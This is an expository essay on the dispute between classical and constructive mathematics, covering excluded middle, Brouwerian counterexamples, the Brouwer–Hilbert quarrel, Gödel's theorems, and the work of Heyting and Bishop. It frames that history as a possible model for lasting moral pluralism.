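# Classical and constructive mathematics side by side: a model for lasting moral pluralism?

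## What do classical and constructive mathematicians disagree about?

Classical mathematics is the ordinary mathematics of schools, universities and most journals. Constructive mathematics is a smaller tradition that uses a stricter logic, and in which proving that something exists requires a method for finding it. In the 1920s the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer attacked the logic of classical mathematics, and his German contemporary David Hilbert defended it, but neither completed his programme. Most mathematicians stayed with classical mathematics, a minority still works constructively, and neither community has eliminated, absorbed or silenced the other. Moral philosophy also has rival standards. Consequentialism, for instance, judges an act by its results, while contractualism judges it by whether it fits principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Could moral frameworks such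 as these, held by very capable minds, coexist as the two kinds of mathematics do, and could that last? Judging the comparison requires understanding the mathematical disagreement, which comes down to a couple of logical laws and the meaning of the words "or" and "there exists".

### Two laws of classical logic

The law of excluded middle is the principle that every statement is either true or false, so "P or not P" holds for any statement P. Double negation elimination is the rule that allows one to infer "P" from "not not P". A mathematician uses this rule to prove P by assuming that P is false and deriving a contradiction. The rule follows directly from excluded middle, because "not not P" rules out "not P" and leaves only P. Excluded middle also follows from the rule, by a short proof.

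Classical mathematicians use both laws without restriction. They may split a proof into a case where P is true and a case where P is false without knowing which case holds, and they may prove that an object exists by deriving a contradiction from the assumption that it doesn't.

Constructive mathematicians accept neither as a general law, because of what they take an assertion to be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* treats two conditions as fundamental to every constructivist philosophy. A proposition counts as true only once someone has proved it, and a proof that an object exists must also show how to find the object. Under the first condition, asserting "P or not P" for every P amounts to claiming that every mathematical statement has a proof or a refutation. The same encyclopedia's *Intuitionism in Mathematics* recounts that Brouwer saw this in 1908.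 He treated whether excluded middle is valid as the same question as whether unsolvable mathematical problems can exist, and he found no sign of a proof that they cannot.

The usual example is Goldbach's conjecture, which claims that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Computers have confirmed it for numbers below 4 × 10¹⁸, but nobody has proved it or found an exception. A classical mathematician holds that the conjecture is either true or false, even though we don't know which. A constructivist declines to assert that it is either true or false until someone has a way of telling which.

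### What counts as a proof

Constructivists specify precisely what they want by explaining each logical word in terms of what counts as a proof of a statement built with it. This account is named after Brouwer, his student Arend Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov.

| Statement | What a constructive proof consists of |
|---|---|
| P and Q | A proof of P together with a proof of Q |
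| P or Q | A proof of P or a proof of Q, with the knowledge of which it is |
| If P then Q | An algorithm that converts any proof of P into a proof of Q |
| Not P | A proof that P leads to an absurdity such as 0 = 1 |
| There exists an x with property A | A particular object x and a proof that x has A |
| Every x in S has property A | An algorithm that takes any x, with the data showing that x belongs to S, and proves that x has A |

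Classical and constructive mathematicians agree about "and". They disagree mainly about "or" and "there exists". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Mathematics* explains that classical logic gives these words a wider sense, in which "P or Q" means only that P and Q cannot both be false, and "there exists an x with property A" means only that it is contradictory for every x to lack A. Classical mathematicians can therefore define "or" using "and" and "not", but constructivists cannot. Constructivists also cannot replace "if P then Q" with "not P, or Q", which classical logic always allows.

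Constructivists require a method for finding the answer, but the method need not have been carried out. For example, a constructivist accepts that a particular thousand-digit number is prime or not prime, even if nobody has ever checked, because trial division would settle the matter after finitely many steps. Brouwer accepted excluded middle for properties of finite sets for the same reason, since one can check the members one by one and eventually finish. Constructivists call a statement "decidable" when they can prove excluded middle for it.

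Classical and constructive mathematicians begin to disagree when they reason about infinite collections, including the natural numbers. In classical arithmetic, if some natural number has a property, then there is a least number that has it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows why a constructivist cannot accept this in general. Let every number above 0 have a property B, and let 0 have B exactly if Goldbach's conjecture has a counterexample. Then 1 has B, but the least number with B is 0 if a counterexample exists and 1 if none does, so finding it would settle the conjecture.

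Constructivists accept some proofs by contradiction, including the standard proof that √2 is irrational. Constructive mathematics is often described as mathematics without proof by contradiction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a misunderstanding. To prove that √2 is irrational, suppose that √2 = p/q, a fraction in lowest terms. Then p² = 2q², so p is even, say p = 2r. It follows that q² = 2r², so q is even as well, which contradicts the assumption that the fraction was in lowest terms. This proves that √2 is not a fraction, because proving "not P" means deriving an absurdity from P. Constructivists do not accept that deriving an absurdity from "not P" proves P. They conclude only "not not P".

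### One theorem, two proofs

The difference is easiest to see in the theorem that there are irrational numbers a and b such that a to the power b is rational. This theorem has a short proof of each kind.

The classical proof looks at the number √2^√2, that is, √2 raised to the power √2, and splits into two cases.

- If √2^√2 is rational, let a = √2 and b = √2. Both are irrational, and a to the power b is rational by assumption.
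- If √2^√2 is irrational, let a = √2^√2 and b = √2. Then a to the power b is (√2^√2)^√2 = √2^(√2 × √2) = √2² = 2, which is rational.

One of the two cases must hold by excluded middle, so the theorem is true. But the argument leaves two candidate pairs of numbers and no way to choose between them. The second pair is the right one because √2^√2 is irrational, which takes a separate proof.

For the constructive proof, let a = √2 and b = log₂ 9, the exponent that turns 2 into 9. Since √2 is 2 to the power ½, a to the power b is 2 to the power ½ log₂ 9, or √9, which is 3. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this pair and leaves the reader to check that both numbers are irrational. The argument above shows that √2 is irrational. For log₂ 9, suppose it equals p/q with p and q positive whole numbers. Then 2 to the power p equals 9 to the power q, which is impossible because the first is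 even and the second is odd.

A strict constructivist can ask for a slightly stronger definition of "irrational", under which one can calculate a positive distance between the number and any given fraction. √2 passes this test too. For a fraction p/q between 0 and 2, p² and 2q² are different whole numbers, so they differ by at least 1, and a line of algebra shows that √2 is more than 1/(4q²) away from p/q.

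Both communities accept the second proof, though a classical mathematician might think it more trouble than necessary. The two communities disagree about whether the first proof had already established the theorem.

### A real number whose sign nobody can decide

Somebody found the missing information in the √2 example, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses Goldbach's conjecture to construct a case in which nobody has.

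Go through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and write down an infinite sequence of digits a₁, a₂, a₃, … as you go. Write 0 as long as every even number so far has been the sum of two primes. If you ever meet one that is not, write 1 at that point and for ever after. Now let x be the real number whose binary expansion is 0.a₁a₂a₃…, that is, x = a₁/2 + a₂/4 + a₃/8 + …

By constructive standards, x is a legitimate number because anyone can compute it to any desired accuracy by checking enough even numbers. Computer searches have already shown that roughly its first two quintillion digits are 0. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, x is exactly 0. If the first counterexample is at place N, x equals 2¹⁻ᴺ, which is tiny but positive. So x is not negative, but nobody can now tell whether it is zero or positive. If the definition is changed to put a minus sign in front of the number when the first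 counterexample is at an odd place, nobody can now tell whether the result is positive, negative or zero.

Suppose a constructivist accepted the claim that every real number is either zero or nonzero, where "nonzero" means that one can find a fraction strictly between 0 and the size of the number. The claim would have to come with a method for deciding which, and applying that method to x would settle the conjecture. If the answer is "zero", all the digits are 0 and the conjecture is true. If the answer is "nonzero", the method also gives a whole number N such that x is greater than 2⁻ᴺ. One of the first N digits must then be a 1, because otherwise x would be at most 2⁻ᴺ, so by checking those digits we would find an even number that is not the sum of two primes. Constructivists call this type of argument a Brouwerian counterexample. It shows that a constructive proof of the claim would solve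 an open problem, but it does not refute the claim.

Nothing here depends on Goldbach in particular. The same reasoning works for any sequence of 0s and 1s, and what it brings out is the limited principle of omniscience, or LPO:

> Every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or is all 0s.

Classically this is trivial, an instance of excluded middle. Constructively it would require an algorithm that inspects any infinite sequence and, after finitely many steps, either gives the position of a 1 or establishes that there is none. There are firmer reasons for refusing LPO than our present ignorance about primes. One comes from the theory of computation. Take any computer program and let the nth digit be 1 if the program has stopped by step n, and 0 otherwise. The algorithm LPO calls for could determine whether any given program ever stops, but no algorithm can do that for all programs,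 as classical mathematicians also accept. The other reason comes from Kripke models, which are structures in which everything provable in intuitionistic logic holds. (Intuitionistic logic is the logic that fits the table above; Heyting published axioms for it in 1930.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a Kripke model showing that LPO has no constructive derivation.

A particular example stops working once the open problem behind it is solved. Goldbach's conjecture was still open in September 2026, when the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), reported that an AI system had proved a related, weaker statement, in which each of the two summands need only have an odd number of prime factors. Constructivists also used to build examples from the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 closely tied to the distribution of primes. In November 2026 Levent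 Alpöge released a proof of it, 17 million lines long, written for the proof-checking program Lean. Within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, also requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. A constructivist who loses an example this way can build the same kind of number from another open problem. The status of LPO doesn't change, because it covers all sequences at once and no single theorem could supply the algorithm.

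Constructivists disagree among themselves about which principles to accept. According to Markov's principle, if a sequence of 0s and 1s has been shown not to be all 0s, one may conclude that it contains a 1, because a search through the terms must eventually find one. But there is no limit on how long the search will take, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most constructive mathematicians regard the principle at least with suspicion.

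### Refusing a law without denying it

It would be natural to suppose that someone who will not assert "P or not P" thinks that some statement is neither true nor false. Constructive logic rules this out. For any statement P whatever, a constructivist can prove "not not (P or not P)":

1. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that "P or not P" is absurd.
2. If P held, then "P or not P" would hold, which contradicts step 1. So P leads to an absurdity, and that is a proof of "not P".
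3. But if "not P" holds, then "P or not P" holds, by its second half.
4. That contradicts step 1 again. So the supposition in step 1 is itself absurd, which means: not not (P or not P).

Each step follows the table. Steps 2 and 4 each prove a negation by deriving an absurdity, so the argument doesn't use double negation elimination. A classical mathematician would add a fifth step, removing the two "nots" to get "P or not P". That step, the only one the constructivist declines to take, completes the short proof that double negation elimination yields excluded middle.

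So a constructivist can never refute "P or not P" for any particular statement P. In the constructivist view, nobody is yet entitled to assert "P or not P" for Goldbach's conjecture, but that doesn't make the conjecture a counterexample to excluded middle.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the general law of excluded middle is provably false in Russian recursive mathematics, a constructive school whose infinite sequences all come from computer programs. This is consistent with the four steps, because the school refutes a claim about all programs together, that each of them either stops or does not. On the constructive reading, that claim amounts to saying that a single algorithm decides the matter for every program, and no such algorithm exists. It doesn't follow that "stops or does not stop" is absurd for any particular program. Constructive mathematics in its minimal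 form, which Errett Bishop developed from 1967, leaves the general law open. One can add excluded middle and get classical mathematics, or add principles that conflict with it and get something like the Russian school's.

### What each side would lose

Giving up excluded middle makes mathematics harder, which gives classical mathematicians a practical reason to keep it. The classical proof about √2^√2 needs hardly any ingenuity, whereas somebody had to think of log₂ 9 for the constructive one. Similarly, for a larger theorem, his basis theorem of 1890, Hilbert was able to prove that certain infinite families of algebraic expressions all have a finite set of generators without having to produce the generators. Classical theorems also appear more general. They apply to every real number and every bounded set, whereas a constructive version often needs an extra hypothesis to supply the information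 a method would use. One classical theorem may also split into several constructive ones.

In exchange, the constructivist gets computational content. A constructive proof that something exists contains, at least in principle, an algorithm for finding it, though the algorithm may be far too slow to run. A classical proof may not contain one. Hermann Weyl, a student of Hilbert's who for a time took Brouwer's side, complained that pure existence proofs "inform the world that a treasure exists without disclosing its location". The extra work can also produce stronger results, because a theorem that gives a way of computing an object contains more information than one that states only that the object exists.

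Brouwer, however, argued from the view that mathematics is a construction of the mind, not from computation. He held that a proof that an object cannot fail to exist does not describe a construction of it. Someone who thinks this will not be persuaded by the convenience of classical methods. A classical mathematician who believes that the number x has a definite sign, whether or not anyone can find it, will not change their mind because no known method computes it.

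## How did the dispute between Brouwer and Hilbert end?

Neither man persuaded the other. In 1928 Hilbert forced Brouwer off the board of a leading journal, and Brouwer largely stopped campaigning for intuitionism, his name for his philosophy and the mathematics he built on it. Within three years Kurt Gödel, a logician in Vienna, published a proof that Hilbert's plan for defending classical mathematics could not work. Most mathematicians kept using classical methods anyway. Historians still disagree about how much the mathematical arguments affected the outcome.

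### From friendship to open conflict

Brouwer set out his view in his 1907 doctoral thesis. According to Franchella's *Shaping the Enemy*, he described mathematics as a series of mental constructions, which people afterwards put into words so that others can repeat them. He held that the laws of logic are regularities in those words, and that studying the words cannot yield mathematics that the constructions don't already contain. He criticized Hilbert as the clearest example of someone who put the words before the constructions. Hilbert wanted to show that systems of axioms were free of contradiction, and Brouwer objected that nobody had proved this was enough for a mathematical object to exist. In 1908 he attacked the law of excluded middle.

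Brouwer's thesis caused no quarrel. The historian Dirk van Dalen suggests in *The War of the Frogs and the Mice* (1990) that this was probably because Brouwer wrote it in Dutch and Hilbert never noticed it. The two met in 1909 at a Dutch seaside resort, and Brouwer told a friend that he had talked to Hilbert "as a young apostle to a prophet". Brouwer was then making his name in topology, the study of the properties of shapes that stretching and bending don't change, and Hilbert admired the work. In 1912 Hilbert wrote a warm letter recommending him for a chair in Amsterdam. In 1919 he offered Brouwer a chair at his own university, Göttingen, but Brouwer turned it down. Rowe's *Brouwer and Hausdorff* (2024) dates the offer to 1920.

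By then Brouwer was promoting his views in German. In September 1920, at a meeting of German mathematicians in Bad Nauheim, he asked whether every real number has a decimal expansion, and answered no. He took his example from the digits of π, but the number built from Goldbach's conjecture, in the version that may carry a minus sign, works as well. Add 1 to it and call the result y. To write y in decimals, one must first choose between "1.", which is correct only if y is at least 1, and "0.", which is correct only if y is at most 1 (since 0.999… equals 1). Choosing requires knowing that the original number is not negative, or knowing that it is not positive, and nobody knows either. So nobody can write down even the first digit of y, although anyone can compute y as accurately as they like. Felix Hausdorff, a leading set theorist, later dismissed such reasoning in a letter as "castration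 mathematics".

The dispute became a public fight when Hermann Weyl joined Brouwer. Weyl had already published work on foundations that departed from Hilbert's views. In a 1921 essay he announced a new crisis in the foundations of mathematics and declared that Brouwer was the revolution. He had sent the text to Brouwer the year before, calling it a "propaganda pamphlet" to "rouse the sleepers". Hilbert had not answered any of Brouwer's own papers, but he answered Weyl in a public lecture in Hamburg in the summer of 1921. He said that Brouwer was repeating an old attempted coup, which would fail, and was not the revolution Weyl had declared.

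Brouwer tried to bring Weyl to Amsterdam, but Weyl preferred to remain in Zurich and soon withdrew from the debate. Rowe judges that his withdrawal left the terms of the debate even less clear than before. By the end of 1928, one of Hilbert's closest allies was proposing that Weyl join Hilbert as an editor of the journal from which Brouwer was being driven out.

### Hilbert's plan

Hilbert answered Brouwer with a research programme as well as polemic. Since 1900 he had wanted a proof that the axioms of arithmetic can never lead to a contradiction. The need became more pressing in 1902, when Bertrand Russell's paradox became known. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself if and only if it isn't. The informal set theory of the day was inconsistent because it allowed such a set. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo, who worked with Hilbert, published axioms that blocked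 the known paradoxes. Both men still wanted a proof that no further contradiction could turn up (Glasman, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of the Consistency Programme*).

In the 1920s Hilbert and his collaborator Paul Bernays developed a method for finding a consistency proof. The first step is to write the axioms and the rules of logic, including excluded middle, in a symbolic language so exact that a proof becomes a finite list of formulas that anyone can check mechanically. The second is to ignore what the formulas mean, study the lists themselves, and show that no list that follows the rules ends in "0 = 1". One way to do this is to find a property that every axiom has, that every rule preserves, and that "0 = 1" lacks.

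For the second step, Hilbert allowed only elementary reasoning about finite arrangements of symbols, which Brouwer also accepted. So if the plan had worked, Brouwer would have had to concede that using excluded middle in classical mathematics never leads to a contradiction.

Even a consistency proof would not have led Brouwer to concede that classical mathematics is correct. In 1924 he wrote that there was no reason to give up hope of finding such a proof, but that it would have no mathematical value. He argued that an incorrect theory is still incorrect if no contradiction refutes it, just as a criminal policy is still criminal if no court can stop it. In 1928 he added that justifying classical mathematics by its consistency is circular. Inferring that a theorem is true because it leads to no absurdity relies on double negation elimination, which is as much in dispute as excluded middle.

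Brouwer and Hilbert disagreed about what a consistency proof would be worth, and progress towards one could not have settled that disagreement. Hilbert thought such a proof would remove the only serious doubt about classical methods, but Brouwer doubted whether classical existence theorems describe anything that a mind has constructed.

For a few years Brouwer seemed to be gaining ground. His lectures in Berlin in 1927 caused a stir, and there was popular talk of a putsch in mathematics. He could also point out that Hilbert had not yet produced the proof. In a paper of 1928 he listed four insights that he expected Hilbert's side to accept sooner or later:

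- Hilbert's study of formal proofs itself relies on intuitive mathematics of the whole numbers.
- Excluded middle is certain only for finite domains, and nobody should apply it blindly beyond them.
- To assert excluded middle is to assert that every mathematical problem is solvable.
- A consistency proof cannot justify classical mathematics, because of the circle just described.

After that, he wrote, the choice between the two schools would be only "a question of taste". But as Franchella points out, a formalist who accepted all four would have given up what made formalism a rival, leaving only a choice of label. Hilbert claimed in these years that the consistency proof for arithmetic was nearly finished.

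### The Mathematische Annalen affair

A fight over the journal *Mathematische Annalen* ended Brouwer's campaign. It was the most prestigious journal in mathematics, and a place on its board was an honour. In 1928 it had four chief editors: Hilbert, Albert Einstein, the Greek mathematician Constantin Carathéodory, and Otto Blumenthal, a former student of Hilbert's who ran its daily business. Brouwer was one of eight associate editors, and he refereed with great care. He had published three papers on intuitionistic mathematics in the journal between 1925 and 1927, so Hilbert's side was not keeping his mathematics out of print.

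The open quarrels of these years were about politics. After the First World War the victors' scientific organisations boycotted German scientists, and Brouwer, though Dutch, took the Germans' side. In 1925 he and Ludwig Bieberbach, a Berlin mathematician on the board, opposed inviting French authors to contribute to a volume in memory of Bernhard Riemann, and the volume came out without any. In 1928 Brouwer urged German mathematicians to stay away from the International Congress in Bologna, where he thought the organisers would tolerate them as second-rate guests. Hilbert wanted to restore international contacts and led a large German delegation there in August. In a private note from about this time he accused Brouwer of political blackmail and of wanting to rule German mathematics.

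Hilbert was also seriously ill. Doctors had diagnosed pernicious anaemia in 1925, when it was normally fatal, and although a new treatment had saved his life, he still had symptoms. On 15 October 1928 he wrote to Einstein that he would under no circumstances remain on a board with Brouwer. He gave three reasons: Brouwer's last circular before Bologna had insulted him and most German mathematicians, Brouwer's hostility to sympathetic foreigners made him unsuitable as an editor, and Hilbert wanted to keep Göttingen as the journal's base.

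Einstein refused to sign. He told Hilbert that he respected Brouwer's mind but considered him a psychopath, and advised Hilbert to grant him "the liberty of a jester". If Hilbert couldn't bear that, he should do what he had to, but without Einstein's name. Carathéodory was unhappy too. He thought Brouwer had done more for the journal than any other editor, and told Einstein that Bologna was a pretext and that Hilbert feared Brouwer would endanger the journal after Hilbert's death.

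Hilbert sent his dismissal letter anyway. In the short note, he cited "the incompatibility of our views on fundamental matters" and claimed that Blumenthal and Carathéodory approved. Brouwer was asked in a telegram from Berlin to do nothing until Carathéodory had spoken to him, so he left the letter unopened. Carathéodory arrived on 30 October and, according to Brouwer, begged him to accept the injury out of compassion, because Hilbert was in no state to answer for his actions. Three days later Brouwer replied that he would treat Hilbert as a man of unsound mind only if Hilbert's wife and doctor asked him to in writing.

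Brouwer lost friends over that reply. Blumenthal, who had been close to him for years, told the other editors that Hilbert had judged Brouwer's character better than Blumenthal himself had. Brouwer then appealed to the whole board, and he and Bieberbach visited the publisher, Ferdinand Springer. According to Springer's record, they warned him that his firm might get a reputation for lacking national feeling, but he was unmoved. Several editors would not support the dismissal, and Bieberbach protested that nobody could justify an injustice by quoting what its victim had written in anger about it. Einstein, pressed again to take sides, compared the affair to the war of the frogs and the mice, an ancient Greek burlesque.

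Carathéodory got legal advice from a colleague in Munich, who told him that Hilbert's letter had no legal force and that a court might count the associate editors as full members of the board. If so, the safe course was to dissolve the entire board and form a new one. (Rowe credits the plan to Hilbert's allies Richard Courant and Harald Bohr, while in van Dalen's account Bohr's proposal was a variant of Carathéodory's.) The publisher's contract, signed in 1920, let Springer continue the journal as he liked if the chief editors gave it up voluntarily. By the middle of December all four, including Einstein, had agreed. On 27 December 1928 Hilbert and Springer thanked everyone for their work and told them of the change. Hilbert and Blumenthal returned, joined by Hilbert's former student Erich Hecke, and the new board had no associate editors. The letters show that Brouwer was removed in 1928,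 though some reference works give 1920, the year of the contract.

Brouwer protested for some months and then went quiet. He published almost nothing between 1930 and 1948. In 1935 he launched his own journal, *Compositio Mathematica*, which covered all of mathematics and was not a platform for intuitionism.

### Why intuitionism stayed small

Van Dalen thinks the affair ended the foundational dispute in practice. He considers it very unlikely that intuitionism would have become the dominant doctrine, but thinks it had a real chance of becoming a recognised, if limited, activity. Instead Brouwer withdrew with a handful of followers, and constructive mathematics took some forty years to recover. The dates fit, since Bishop's book appeared in 1967, about forty years after the affair of 1928. But the explanation holds only if constructive mathematics relied heavily on Brouwer's energy, with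 few others ready to carry it on after he lost his editorial post.

Rowe agrees that the struggle for the journal was decisive but thinks the intellectual issues mattered only marginally to it. He argues that the crisis drew relatively little attention after the exchanges of 1921 and 1922, and that foundations hardly came up in Brouwer's letters before 1928. German mathematicians were divided instead by the old rivalry between Göttingen and Berlin and by the politics of the boycott. The mathematics of Bieberbach, Brouwer's main ally, had very little to do with foundations.

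The letters partly support him. According to the Einstein Papers' editors, Hilbert did not mention the foundations dispute when he gave Einstein his reasons, and Blumenthal expressly denied that it was a motive. Brouwer, however, listed it among the causes of Hilbert's anger, along with Bologna and the chair he had declined. The phrase about "fundamental matters" in the dismissal note could refer to the dispute or to these other causes. Blumenthal was writing as Hilbert's advocate, so his denial is weaker evidence than Hilbert's omission. Seven years of public argument very likely helped sour the two men on each other, but the letters give no sign that Hilbert was trying to suppress a kind of mathematics. Courant even proposed that Springer offer to publish Brouwer's foundational work in future, though nobody knows whether Springer made the offer.

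However, a quarrel among German editors can't explain why mathematicians elsewhere did not take up intuitionism, or why Weyl retreated from it well before the quarrel. The simplest explanation is that mathematicians thought Brouwer was asking them to give up too much, including proofs they trusted and many of the theorems that rested on them. Few saw a need for this. Rowe observes that very few mathematicians thought their subject was in disarray, even if many were sceptical about set theory. In return Brouwer offered papers on special problems, which Rowe describes as nearly unreadable. Hausdorff complained in 1924 that even Hilbert treated intuitionism with too much respect.

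This seems the strongest of the three explanations of why intuitionism remained a minority view, though the affair better explains why the public fighting stopped when it did. But the evidence for this explanation comes from the reactions of a few prominent people, not a survey of the profession. And in the 1920s nobody could say how much mathematics would actually be lost, because nobody had yet worked out how much of ordinary analysis a constructivist could recover.

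### Gödel's theorems

With Brouwer silent, Hilbert appeared to have won. In September 1930 he gave a speech in Königsberg in which he rejected the idea that any problem lies beyond the reach of science, and ended: "We must know. We shall know." One day earlier, in the same city, Gödel had announced the first of the two theorems that undid his programme. He found the second afterwards and published both in 1931. They apply to any consistent system that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs one can check mechanically, as Hilbert required. In outline:

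1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. Claims about what the system can prove then become claims about numbers, which the system can express.
2. Construct a sentence G, about numbers, that holds exactly if the system contains no proof of G.
3. Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could verify by calculation that it is a proof of G. It would then prove "not G" as well, and so be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore has no proof of G, which means that G is true. This is the first incompleteness theorem.
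4. The reasoning in step 3 is elementary enough to carry out inside the system. The system therefore proves "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove "this system is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent system cannot do. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. This is the second theorem.

Both sides can accept the argument, since step 3 uses contradiction only to prove a negation.

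Gödel's second theorem undermined Hilbert's plan to use only a small, safe part of classical mathematics to prove that all of it is consistent. If the whole system cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can. The plan could survive only if some kind of finite reasoning were safe by Hilbert's standards but could not be expressed in the system, and it is hard to see what that would be.

The first theorem shows that no single system of this kind settles every question. Glasman takes it to refute Hilbert's conviction that every mathematical problem is solvable, but that goes a little too far, because a stronger system that adds the consistency of the first one as an axiom can prove G. Gödel showed that mathematicians can never list in advance all the principles they will need, but he did not produce a problem that they can never solve by any means.

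This was close to what Brouwer had been saying. In 1929 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap noted in his diary that a lecture by Brouwer in Vienna had stimulated Gödel's idea that mathematics is inexhaustible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes intuitionism as the only main school of the time that Gödel's results largely reinforced. Brouwer himself made little of them, telling the logician Hao Wang in 1961 that they seemed obvious to him. He had never thought a consistency proof worth having, so learning that Hilbert couldn't have one gave him no new argument.

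Hilbert's side had repeatedly called a consistency proof essential, so it lost by its own standard when his programme failed. According to Glasman, this did not revive the dispute because the opposition had already gone. He quotes van Dalen's verdict that Hilbert won the conflict "in the social sense" and lost it "in the scientific sense", and wonders whether the two can be separated if the social victory helped set theory survive the scientific defeat.

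This is partly right, but most mathematicians had never made their work depend on the consistency proof Hilbert wanted. Hausdorff wrote in 1908 that objections to mathematics as a whole could be ignored, and that set theorists would agree on axioms in due course. Hilbert had compared mathematicians to builders who put up the living quarters first and see to the foundations later, and called this healthy. Mathematicians who work in that spirit will not give up classical mathematics because it lacks a guarantee of consistency. They would have had to if Gödel had found a contradiction, but he had shown only that a certain kind of consistency proof was impossible. In 1933 he supplied a partial substitute, a translation which shows that classical arithmetic is consistent if constructive arithmetic is.

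### Heyting's peace

Arend Heyting, who took his doctorate under Brouwer in 1925, became the leading intuitionist after him. In papers of 1930 he wrote down formal rules for intuitionistic logic and for parts of intuitionistic mathematics. The Arend Heyting Stichting's *About Heyting* describes this as the first partially successful attempt to formalise Brouwer's theories. It was an odd project for a student of Brouwer's, who held that no language could capture mathematics. The rules let classical mathematicians learn exactly which inferences an intuitionist accepts, and study them as another logical system, without first adopting a philosophy of the mind. Brouwer told Wang that he considered Heyting's formalisation more important than Gödel's theorems.

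Heyting's explanation of the logical words in terms of proofs, which underlies the earlier table of constructive proofs, spread even further. Like Brouwer, Heyting understood a proof as a mental construction, but others found that his explanation also works with different notions of proof. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic*, it has since been used in other kinds of constructive mathematics, in computer science and in linguistics.

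Heyting also changed what intuitionists claimed for themselves. In his 1949 inaugural lecture he said that every view of the foundations was open to criticism, and that even within intuitionistic mathematics some parts were more evident than others. In 1953 he described formalists and intuitionists as each developing one side of classical mathematics, neither of which could stand alone. Formalists need some understanding of meaning to choose their systems, and intuitionists in practice calculate with formulas. In 1958 he wrote that each school had been wrong to think itself the only correct one.

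Heyting's textbook *Intuitionism: An Introduction* (1956) opens with a dialogue in which an intuitionist defends his position against several critics. The classical mathematician objects that intuitionism covers only part of mathematics, and Heyting replies that it studies a different object. When the intuitionist suggests that he and the formalist differ mainly in taste, the formalist offers a truce: "If you will not quarrel with formalism, neither will I with intuitionism." At this point Heyting refers to Carnap, who had argued for tolerance between logical systems.

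Brouwer had also spoken of taste in 1928, but only as something that would apply after his opponents had accepted his four points. Franchella points out that Heyting set no such conditions. Heyting did not say that classical mathematicians were right, though. He still thought that believing in mathematical objects nobody has constructed led to metaphysical difficulties, which could be avoided only by keeping such objects out of mathematics. He did so in his own work but no longer demanded it of everyone else.

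## What did Bishop change, and how much of analysis did he recover?

Errett Bishop, an American analyst already well known for his classical work, did not want a truce between classical and constructive mathematics. In the preface to his *Foundations of Constructive Analysis* (1967), he declared Brouwer's movement long dead. Crosilla quotes his explanation in *Bishop's Mathematics*. Brouwer's disciples had compromised with the classical outlook, and oddities in Brouwer's own system made it look vague or even ridiculous to working mathematicians. But Bishop thought the main cause was that the intuitionists had never convinced mathematicians that they could give up classical methods without crippling their subject. Hilbert had compared depriving mathematicians of excluded middle to taking away an astronomer's telescope or a boxer's fists. Bishop replied by writing an advanced analysis textbook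 that did not use excluded middle.

### What he kept from Brouwer and what he dropped

Bishop agreed with Brouwer about what was wrong with classical mathematics, and called it a lack of "numerical meaning". A statement has numerical meaning if it predicts the result of a whole-number calculation that a person could, in principle, finish. So he kept the strict readings of "or" and "there exists". Classical mathematics, he wrote, deals with operations that God could carry out, and such a God would at least need to be able to search an infinite sequence to its end, which is what LPO requires.

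Bishop dropped free choice sequences. An infinite sequence normally comes with a rule that fixes every term in advance. Brouwer also allowed sequences whose terms somebody chooses one at a time, so that only finitely many terms exist at any moment. A method that assigns a whole number to every such sequence must therefore produce its answer from finitely many terms. It must give the same answer for every sequence that begins with those terms, which is a form of continuity. Brouwer used arguments of this kind to prove that every function on the whole real line is continuous, meaning that its values never jump.

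Classical mathematics has many functions that jump, such as the one that is 0 at every negative number and 1 everywhere else. An intuitionist replies that this is not a function on the whole real line, because nobody can work out its value at the possibly negative version of the number built from Goldbach's conjecture.

Bishop saw no numerical meaning in a sequence whose terms are still being chosen. He wrote of Brouwer's theory that "this terrible price buys little or nothing of real mathematical value". When he needed a function to be continuous, he required it to come with a rule stating how accurately the input must be known to get a given accuracy in the output. He could then do analysis without answering Brouwer's question of why such a rule should always be available. The logician Georg Kreisel agreed that mathematical practice lost nothing by this, but pointed out that Bishop had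 left the question unanswered.

### A common core and its extensions

Bishop dropped Brouwer's special principles, so every proof in his mathematics is also a classical proof. Crosilla cites the logician Solomon Feferman, who thought that a mathematician with no philosophical preparation could read Bishop's book as ordinary analysis and be puzzled only by some of the definitions and the more roundabout proofs. Intuitionists and the Russian school can accept every theorem too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this partly to Bishop's refusal to specify what he meant by a "finite routine", which lets each school interpret the phrase in its own way.

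Bishop's mathematics is therefore a common core of classical and intuitionistic mathematics. Classical mathematics adds excluded middle and the axiom of choice, which lets you pick a member from each of infinitely many sets without a rule. Intuitionistic mathematics instead adds Brouwer's continuity principle and his fan theorem, a principle about branching trees that classical mathematicians also accept.

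Nobody can consistently add everything at once, because excluded middle contradicts the continuity principle:

1. By excluded middle, every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s either contains a 1 or is all 0s.
2. So there is a function F that has the value 1 at every sequence containing a 1, and the value 0 at the sequence of all 0s.
3. By the continuity principle, the first N terms, for some N, settle the value of F at the sequence of all 0s. Every sequence that begins with N zeros must then have the value 0.
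4. But a sequence of N zeros followed by a 1 contains a 1, so its value is 1, which is a contradiction.

Step 1 is just LPO, so LPO alone conflicts with Brouwer's principle. Bishop's mathematics can therefore neither prove nor refute LPO, provided its intuitionistic and classical extensions are both consistent. An intuitionist would have to accept any proof of LPO given there, and a classical mathematician would have to accept any refutation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against concluding that Brouwer refuted any classical theorem, since he meant something different by "function" and "real number".

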